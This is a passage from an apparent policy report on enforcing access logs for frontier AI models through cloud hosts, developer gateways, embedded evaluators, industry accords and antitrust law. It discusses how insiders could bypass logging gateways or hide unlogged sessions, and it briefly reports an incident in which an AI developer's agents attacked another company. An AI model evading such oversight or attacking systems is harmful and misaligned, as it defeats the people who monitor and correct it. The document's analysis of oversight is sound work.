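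Even if the rule survives, its test is where a customer has its headquarters, so a host can comply fully without learning who at an American developer used a model, or with what safeguards. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A host that wanted receipts from an American developer would have to demand them in its own contract.

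### Three customers who lost their service

Hosts have used such contract terms before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. Amazon told Parler on Saturday 9 January that it would suspend the account just before midnight on Sunday. It said it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over several weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material. Apple and Google had just dropped Parler's app, and a group of Amazon employees had publicly urged the company to act.

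Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract also let Amazon suspend a customer that broke its rules. Parler returned on 15 February with a smaller host, after five weeks offline.

Microsoft acted even faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later its staff lost access to their Microsoft email and meeting software. Nayara complained that Microsoft had given no notice and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It went to the Delhi High Court and, according to Indian press reports, turned to Rediff, a local email provider. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July and said it was discussing the matter with the EU. The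 case shows that a government can cause a suspension in a country it doesn't govern, although email is much easier to replace than a data centre full of AI chips.

Microsoft's other decision that year involved Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which was also facing protests from its staff, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry.

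The unit had little need of a remedy by then. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article, which came out seven weeks before the announcement, and that intelligence sources said it planned to take them to Amazon.

Smith's announcement also shows limits on what hosts can see. He said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking the company's terms. Microsoft could have kept hosting the recordings for years if nobody outside the company had spoken up.

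None of these hosts detected the problem through routine monitoring and then acted without outside pressure. A missing receipt would at least give a host a reason to act that didn't come from outsiders. The cases are weaker evidence about how a host would treat a large AI developer. Parler reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month, when Amazon's cloud business was taking in about $1 billion a week.

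### Hosts that own part of their customers

Frontier developers differ from other customers because cloud hosts stand to earn so much from two of them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a small tracker of AI computing contracts, attributes $730.4 billion of the contracts' value to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Some totals include optional amounts that the developers may never spend.

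| Host | Stake in a frontier developer | Computing that developers have agreed to buy from it | Rival models of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic after its share sale; about 5% of OpenAI | $248 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI | yes |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic after its share sale | at least $114.5 billion from Anthropic | yes |
| Microsoft | about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; some Anthropic stock | $250 billion from OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic | yes |
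| Oracle | none known | about $300 billion from OpenAI | no |
| SpaceXAI | none known | up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic | yes |

The figures for the Anthropic stakes come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon could raise its share to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* gives Amazon's stake in OpenAI. Microsoft announced its stake when OpenAI restructured, and later share sales have probably diluted it. Nvidia has agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock, which makes the leading chipmaker less independent too.

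These stakes bring little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's prospectus, business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has no board seat and can't send an observer.

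Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic, however, is a problem if Amazon is the one that must refuse unlogged use. Even without votes, Amazon would lose money if Anthropic's share price fell, and news that Anthropic had stopped logging privileged access would lower it. Amazon would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about missing receipts and resolve the matter privately. Chrome's team had no such stake in the CAs it refused, apart from Google's own.

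Rivalry, however, could give a host a reason to refuse. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its hosts might favour their own models, and a host that refused Anthropic over a brief gap in the log could win some of Anthropic's customers. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the host had acted to protect the log or to increase its own sales. Anthropic rents computing from a direct rival, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. At full capacity Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

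Oracle could hardly afford to turn OpenAI away, since OpenAI accounts for all of its roughly $300 billion in contracts by AIStockWire's count. In other respects, Oracle looks the most independent host in the table, with no known stake and no rival model.

Google, SpaceXAI and Meta build frontier models and run them in their own data centres. Meta has also signed contracts for $65.2 billion of outside computing, so another host could refuse it some capacity, but Meta could run sensitive work in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal, and they would apply the same duties to its data centre division. The law could require that, but it couldn't make the division independent of the executives whose unlogged sessions it was supposed to stop.

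Other developers are also reducing their dependence on cloud hosts. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) described an industry in which developers of large models had to make a deal with Microsoft, Amazon or Google, because building the same infrastructure themselves cost too much. Anthropic is now trying a middle course called Anthropic Direct. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic leases the computing equipment, while other companies provide the buildings and power and run the sites. Those companies could still switch off the electricity, but would probably see even less of the work than a cloud host does.

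Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across several types of chip from different suppliers. No single host can therefore check all its use, the way Chrome can check every certificate shown to a Chrome user. If Amazon demanded receipts and SpaceXAI didn't, a secret session could run at SpaceXAI. Heim and colleagues see the same weakness in their own scheme and want common reporting standards, so nobody can escape the rules by splitting work between hosts.

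Moving the whole business would be much harder. Anthropic expects a change of provider to be "costly, time-consuming", and its customers already want more computing than it can supply. A few hosts acting together could therefore put severe commercial pressure on the developers that rent from them. This wouldn't bother ordinary users, since only a handful of developers would have to set up the logging. But the hosts would have trouble stopping a small secret project.

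### When the receipts stop

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a host takes in $300 million a day, including $30 million from one developer. The developer earns $200 million a day from its own customers and does 40% of its computing at this host. Their contract requires a receipt from an independent log operator every hour, covering all sessions in that hour. Even an hour with no sessions needs a receipt, so the developer can't explain a missing receipt by claiming that nobody used the model.

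1. At 14:00 no receipt arrives. The host checks whether other developers' receipts are still coming in. They are, so the log itself seems to be working.
2. At 14:10 the host looks at its meters. The developer's chips are as busy as they were that morning, so someone is using them without a receipt.
3. At 15:00 a second receipt is missing. The developer blames a faulty software update and asks for a day to fix it. The host can't test this explanation without reading the developer's code.
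4. At 16:00 the host stops giving the developer any extra chips. Heim and colleagues suggest graded measures like this, including fines and reduced capacity.
5. At 20:00, after six hours, the contract allows the host to suspend the account.

A six-hour grace period would have been long enough to cover the 2018 outage of Google's logs, but an insider could use the model unlogged during that time, as they could under a long chip licence.

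If the host goes through with the suspension, the developer can move half of the affected work to its other hosts. In the earlier model's terms, the developer loses s(1 − d)R, or 0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million = $40 million a day. Each side's total loss depends on who pays for the idle chips.

| Who pays for the idle chips | Host's daily loss | Developer's daily loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer, because the contract allows the suspension | $0 | $40 million |
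| Nobody, because the host had no right to suspend | $30 million | $10 million |

In the first row, the developer loses $40 million in sales and still pays its usual $30 million fee for chips it can't use. In the second row, it doesn't pay the fee, so the suspension costs it little in cash, although its research also slows down.

The outcome in the second row could be far worse for the host under a real contract. Anthropic must pay its minimum to Amazon, Google and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips, but it can end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Suspending service without a clear right to do so might count as such a breach. With nine years left at $30 million a day, the host in the example would risk losing almost $100 billion. No sensible host would take that risk over a few missing receipts unless the contract had required them from the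 start.

The developer could hold out, but not for long. It could pause some research and use those chips to serve paying customers, ask a court to restore the account, as Parler did, or threaten to take its next contract elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, and a business whose software has stopped working may not come back. Restarting the receipts would cost much less than losing customers, so an honest developer would probably do it the same day.

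The host's directors would also watch the share price. If the host owned 14.7% of the developer, as Amazon would of Anthropic, and the suspension cut the developer's value by $50 billion, the host would lose about $7.4 billion on paper, equal to eight months of the developer's fees. A director might well suggest giving the developer another day before suspending it.

An executive planning to misuse the model would try to evade these checks by disguising secret sessions as routine research or running them in a data centre that didn't require receipts. Meanwhile, the company would keep sending hourly receipts for its ordinary work. To catch the secret sessions, hosts would need proof that every machine, including those developers own, was running the approved logging program.

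## Could a few developers enforce logging on themselves and each other?

A developer can see things that chipmakers and cloud hosts can't, because its own software checks the account behind each request, applies the safeguards and sends the work to the chips. It could therefore require a receipt before a session starts, without new hardware and without anyone reading a customer's code. But the developer may most need to refuse its own executives.

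A developer could refuse unlogged use by its own staff, or by outside customers who run its models where it can't see them. It could also agree on a common rule with other developers, who would penalise anyone that broke it. A developer is more independent of its customers than of its own staff. Rival developers have even less reason to protect one another, but few ways to stop one another.

### Refusing one's own staff

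Suppose the developer from the four-entry log keeps its model's weights encrypted, and only a program called the gateway can obtain the key.

1. At 11:30 the senior insider asks for a session with the cyber safeguards off.
2. The gateway sends the insider's name, the time and the safeguard settings to an outside log operator.
3. The log operator returns a receipt.
4. The gateway checks the receipt and unlocks the model for that session.

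If no receipt arrives, the model stays locked. A junior researcher, or a thief with a stolen password, would struggle to bypass this. But a senior insider could tell an engineer to build a second gateway, or could use an unencrypted copy of the weights. The company could require two people to approve every change to the gateway, but both may report to the same executive.

The gateway would still be worth having, because an executive who wanted a secret route around it would have to ask two engineers, and either could refuse or tell others.

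Some companies have internal audit teams that are separate from their product teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that these teams aren't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. An outsider therefore has to check that the gateway is the only way to reach the model.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither pledge mentioned keeping a record of who used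 a model and with what privileges.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. METR might therefore find an executive's sessions in Anthropic's internal records, if Anthropic keeps them and nobody has altered them. It may have more trouble checking privileged access Anthropic has given a special customer.

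If METR finds a breach, it can publish its findings. Anthropic says it can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. The commitment sets no penalty and METR can't stop a session, so METR is an auditor and possibly a whistleblower, but not a refusing party. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it.

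Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that offended a developer could lose both. Brundage and colleagues warn that even when payment doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may worry about losing future work or access.

The two developers had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic reportedly became more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the labs with letting evaluators in, but argues that the labs have stopped short of giving them employee-like access in order to protect intellectual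 property.

Security professionals disagree about how much METR's team could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomes it but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

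To illustrate Krell's objection, suppose a developer logs 100,000 privileged sessions in a month, ten of them improper, and the evaluators read 500 at random. They would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the ten. Software that picked out unusual sessions would improve the odds, but neither method would find a session missing from the log. The evaluators might do better to spend their time inspecting the gateway and looking for ways to bypass it.

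Evaluators' access needs to be logged too, because they often use models without safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyber attack. The precautions they list include audit trails showing who connected to a server and what they did there. A developer that kept these records for evaluators could also keep them for its own executives.

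*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that the law require embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that developers should have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct them. That framework doesn't mention access logs. If a logging law allowed the same 30 days, an insider could turn off the log, finish a secret project and turn the log back on before the company owed a penalty.

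### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, so the accord doesn't cover two of the largest cloud hosts.

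The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on their models
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The controls are for monitoring "the capabilities and alignment" of models and preventing them from hacking other systems, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These clauses cover what a model does and don't require a record of who used it. A company could fail to notice an executive secretly using a model that did exactly as it was told, and still meet all four commitments.

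Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which the text says might later become law. Basu (2026) lists "police yourselves" among the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

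The board committee looks most useful of the four layers for access logging, because it could receive the log directly and ask the chief executive about a strange entry. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him. A committee at Anthropic, where a separate trust can choose most directors, might find it easier to challenge an executive.

### What a stronger outside check would need

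Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to trust the company's claims. The higher levels have much stricter requirements for records. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates in the table in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Records the auditor sees | What could still escape | When feasible |
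|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | a few internal documents, mostly about one system | any deliberate concealment | already |
| AAL-2 | samples of logs; records of how the company allocates computing | anything outside the samples; long-running concealment | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | detailed logs and accounts of computing, with cryptographic proof of where they came from | collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | possibly early 2027 |
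| AAL-4 | tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | possibly late 2027 |

The kind of access log discussed here first appears at AAL-4, along with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 infeasible today. They had in mind cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. A company whose chief executive might be cheating poses a similar problem.

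METR's work at Anthropic falls short even of AAL-3, at which several accredited auditors could examine any part of the company. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing.

A developer might also pass an audit because the auditor looked at the wrong model. Companies keep research versions and internal tools that may have broader permissions than the public product. To find hidden use, auditors would look for computing that the company can't account for and offer bounties to staff who report hidden use. If the company refused access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, but a bad report would not stop the model from running.

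### Refusing customers

Most outside customers use a model through the developer's servers, so the developer can log them without their help. But some customers build the model into their own products, and the developer may see only one business account, without knowing who sent each request. Others, such as armed forces, run the model on closed networks. A developer could require these customers to keep an access log and cut off any that stopped sending receipts.

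OpenAI has shown that it is willing to cut off a large customer. On 28 August 2026 it announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed end date of 12 November. Cursor makes a popular tool for writing software with AI, and its new owner's AI business, SpaceXAI, competes with OpenAI, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to stop supplying it. Programmers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in the sale but would have to switch models or tools.

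They could switch to other developers' models, which Cursor also offered. OpenAI could make it harder for Cursor to do business, but it couldn't cut off its access to AI altogether. If OpenAI had demanded receipts instead, a customer that objected could have switched to a developer that didn't require them. The announcement also gave Cursor eleven weeks to prepare, which is fair to an honest business but far too long if the aim is to stop unlogged use.

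The US Department of Defense was a much more dangerous customer to refuse. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no interest in either use but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions.

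The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks, and Altman said it included similar limits.

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final. Amodei signed the White House accord that September, but the accord did not address which military uses a developer may forbid.

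The dispute was about permitted uses, not receipts, but a developer that demanded receipts from the military could expect similar treatment. A government has powers that no ordinary customer has, and it may be able to replace one developer with another in a day. It is also one of the customers whose unlogged use would matter most, because a head of state might use AI to stay in office unlawfully. Still, the department's objection has some merit, because voters did not choose Anthropic to supervise the armed forces.

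### Why rivals might agree, and why one would defect

If every developer required receipts, a customer couldn't avoid them by switching developers. Developers also have reasons of their own to want a common rule. A developer that logs alone faces delays, uses staff time and risks a leak that reveals its research plans, while its competitors don't. One company's disaster can also damage the others. Amodei urged every frontier developer to behave as if it had suffered OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

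More than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were not asking for access logs, but the statement suggests that people at rival companies can agree that they need outside help.

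A simple example with invented numbers shows why the agreement might not hold. Suppose there are two developers, and each one that logs gives them both a benefit of 2 each, through greater public trust and fewer disasters, but loses 3 itself. The table shows what one of the developers gains or loses.

| | Rival logs | Rival doesn't log |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer logs | 1 | −1 |
| Developer doesn't log | 2 | 0 |

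Both are better off if both log than if neither does. But whatever the rival does, each gains one more unit by not logging. The agreement needs a penalty, F, and a chance of detection, p, such that

pF > 1

If the penalty for skipping logging is 10 times what a company gains by it, the chance of detection must be above 10% to deter the company. This calculation applies only to a company that wants to save money or time, not to an executive planning to seize power.

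Rivals can't look inside each other's servers, so they would need someone else to detect cheating. A shared evaluator could inspect each developer's gateway and publish only whether its receipts were complete. METR might be able to do this, since it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who serves several developers could carry secrets between them, even by accident. Anthropic has responded by sealing off METR's team of six, so that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

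Finding a large enough penalty would be harder. Chrome can keep visitors from reaching a website, but OpenAI has no similar control over Anthropic's access to its own model. If OpenAI stopped selling to a developer that broke the rule, that developer's staff would use their own model. Google and SpaceXAI could do Anthropic real harm because they also rent it computing. Other developers would have to persuade hosts, chipmakers or customers to stop doing business with the offender.

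Amodei puts more hope in what he calls a Race to the Top, in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of the practice, and says those companies soon take an interest. thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, recruits can only reward what they can see, and they would know whether a company had announced an access log but not whether its executives could bypass it.

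Amodei doesn't think competition is enough by itself. thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### When a joint refusal breaks antitrust law

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance *Group Boycotts*, a company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but an agreement among competitors to refuse may be illegal, especially if together they have market power. This is a problem for enforcing access logging, because a joint refusal would work only if the developers had enough market power to leave the offender with nowhere else to go.

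Developers who enforced logging on each other would create a situation similar to the one in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). A manufacturer complained that a trade association had refused its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association then wouldn't supply gas for it. The association said it was testing for safety, but the manufacturer said the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that the complaint described a violation of the Sherman Act and let the case go ahead. A small AI developer could make the same complaint if its rivals controlled the log and persuaded cloud hosts to turn it away.

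A good purpose might not make the agreement legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their work. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't use a boycott to stop copying, even if the copying was unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

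Courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of joint rules. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Developers would face less antitrust risk if they agreed only on a technical format for receipts, opened it to everyone on the same terms, and left each company to decide for itself whom to refuse. But a customer refused by one developer could then go to another that would accept them.

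The president's signature on the accord wouldn't protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices were not immune even if officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a private company could still sue regardless of the answer. They may also lobby together for a law requiring logging, because the Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

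## Does the veto deepen the concentration it is meant to check?

If developers lobbied successfully for compulsory logging, the law might require a chipmaker or cloud host to refuse unlogged use. That company could then stop a rival, a customer or even a government department from using a frontier model. Logging is meant to stop a few people from gaining power through exclusive use of these models, but a veto over everyone's use would also give a few people a lot of power.

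The worry can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who can refuse unlogged use can refuse other use too.
2. Whoever defines an acceptable log decides who may operate.
3. The likely holders of the veto are among the powers that the logs should check, or those powers can command them.
4. Nobody can refuse the refusing party.

Giving someone the veto therefore adds to the concentration of power.

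Each of the four premises is partly true, but the conclusion wouldn't quite follow even if they were all wholly true. The veto gives power to the party that can refuse, but it also takes some from a developer's insiders by making it harder for them to use a model in secret. Power becomes more concentrated overall only if the refusing party gains more than the insiders lose.

### Five things a refusing party could gain

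A refusing party might gain power in five ways, and most of them aren't needed for checking receipts.

| Gain | What the holder could do | Does a receipt check need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | stop someone's use | yes |
| Sight of others' activity | learn who uses which models, when and how much | no, a signature is enough |
| Setting standards | decide which logs, formats and deadlines count | someone must do it, but not necessarily the holder |
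| Granting exemptions | let a chosen user through without a receipt | only for emergencies, such as an outage |
| Extracting terms | demand something unrelated in return for access | no |

Farrell and Newman call the power to exclude the chokepoint effect and the power to see the panopticon effect. The power to exclude can also lead to exemptions and bargains. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the ban in July after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it. Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, reports that the official explanation was a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, while insiders credited Huang. Either way, the government had something to trade only because it had blocked the chip.

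A government can extract terms from a company without a formal veto. In August 2025 President Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to be fired. According to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct*, several other technology executives vouched for Tan, who then met Trump and won his praise. Soon afterwards the government announced it was taking a 10% stake in Intel. The order of events doesn't prove that Tan kept his job in exchange for the stake, but a company in that position would find it hard to refuse the government's terms.

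### Can a narrow check stay narrow?

Under Petrie's chip lock, a chip stops working when the authoriser stops signing its licences, whatever the reason. The authoriser could withhold a licence over a missing receipt, an unpaid bill or public criticism of the president. Sastry, Heim and colleagues consider a similar scheme in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which a regulator periodically renews a licence on each chip and the chipmaker handles the administration. They point out that chipmakers could also use it to enforce their own terms of service automatically.

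An engineer might answer that if a company saw only the receipt, it couldn't refuse someone for their politics, because it wouldn't know who they were.

But a log operator still has to issue the receipt. If the only operator declines to record a newspaper's session, the newspaper gets no receipt and the model stays locked. The narrow check has moved discretion from the refusing party to the log operator. The company that maintains the check can also widen it later with a software update. A narrow design makes abuse harder only if users have a choice of logs and someone outside the company inspects the updates.

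### Binding a power that already exists

Some of these companies can already cut users off. Amazon suspended Parler, Microsoft suspended Nayara, and OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, all without any rule about access logs. Governments can block chip exports. A public rule about receipts might therefore limit an existing power instead of creating a new one.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this existing power in a footnote. They write that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated, but that computing providers do not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future." They compare this power to that of social media companies over what people can say online. Parler is an awkward case for them because Amazon took the political network offline three years before the paper, even though it cited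 incitement to violence as the reason.

Whether a rule binds a host depends on its wording. Compare two versions:

- A host must refuse a frontier developer whose receipts are missing.
- A host may refuse a frontier developer only if receipts are missing, or for another reason listed in this law.

Under the "must" version, the host keeps all its old reasons for refusing and gains a new one. Its discretion shrinks only under the "may only" version. Hosts would probably fight that version, because they want to be able to drop customers who don't pay or who attack their networks. Lawmakers could add those reasons to the list, but each addition would give a host another possible excuse to refuse a customer.

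The claim that these companies already have this power is strongest for cloud hosts, which can lock a customer out today. It is much weaker for chips that a customer already owns. Nvidia says it can't switch those chips off, so a licence lock would give someone a new power over machines in other people's buildings. Export controls don't give the American government a comparable switch for chips inside the United States.

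### Who decides what counts as a log?

A logging rule has to specify how quickly receipts must arrive, which operators may sign them and which models it covers. Any of these details could shut someone out. Suppose the rule requires an outside audit that costs $3 million a year. The audit would add 0.03% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but it would take up 15% of a start-up's $20 million budget. A large developer might support a strict standard because it would burden smaller competitors more.

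Exempting small developers would solve much of this problem. Sastry and colleagues want controls on computing to cover only industrial-scale AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. They estimated in 2024 that renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million, far more than a start-up or a university laboratory could pay.

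However, a threshold that spares most companies today may not do so for long, because developers keep using more computing. Sastry and colleagues mention this worry and recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year. They are probably right, but each review also lets someone decide which companies the rule will cover.

A public standard that a computer can check would leave less room for favouritism. The people who write it would have to set the same rule for their friends and their rivals, and they would have no say over individual receipts. They could still favour one company, for example by choosing a format that suits its systems. The danger is greater if one company writes the standard, applies it and can change it at short notice, as Google can with its list of recognised logs. A standards body with no AI products would have less reason to shut anyone out.

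### Who would hold the veto, and who could command them?

Most of the candidates compete with or have invested in the developers they would have to refuse. Even a company with no such interest might have to answer to a head of state, whose own use of AI the log should record.

What happened at Nvidia in November 2026 is evidence of how much influence a president can have over a possible refusing party. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* gives the dates:

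- 11 November: Nvidia's board accepts Huang's resignation, which the company announces the next day.
- 17 November: The chairman, Harvey Jones, says the directors do not intend to bring him back.
- 22 November: The directors vote unanimously to reinstate him.
- 23 November: Nvidia announces the decision.

That Monday, Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*, also quotes the White House communications director, who said the president was "totally involved". Trump said the directors had asked for assurances that Huang's return would not threaten national security, and that his administration had given those assurances.

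Nvidia confirmed part of this account. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said its board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that there was no security risk. Nvidia didn't name the officials. Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting, but Trump told CNBC only that he was "represented" there.

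Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* says that Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped persuade the board. Lutnick's role is particularly relevant because his department controls exports of Nvidia's chips. Huang later told senators that Vance had called him and offered the board access to officials who could give assurances, according to IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me': Jensen Huang Reveals JD Vance's Role in His Return*.

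The directors also had a commercial reason to change their minds. Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since early October and rose by as much as 37% on the news of Huang's return. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School attributes the pressure on the board to both the falling share price and the president's support for Huang (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*). Trump told CNBC he didn't think the board would have acted without him (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen), but he may have wanted to take the credit.

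Trump may have had a financial interest too. He held Nvidia shares worth $12.5 million to $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers run his investments without his input. Huang testified on 3 December that he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

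The directors of the leading AI chipmaker reversed a public decision within five days, after the president had pressed them to, though none of this involved exempting a customer from a rule. John Coffee, a corporate governance expert at Columbia Law School, told Boyle and colleagues that the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". A president who wanted a few sessions to go unlogged would be asking for much less than a new chief executive, and nobody would need to announce it.

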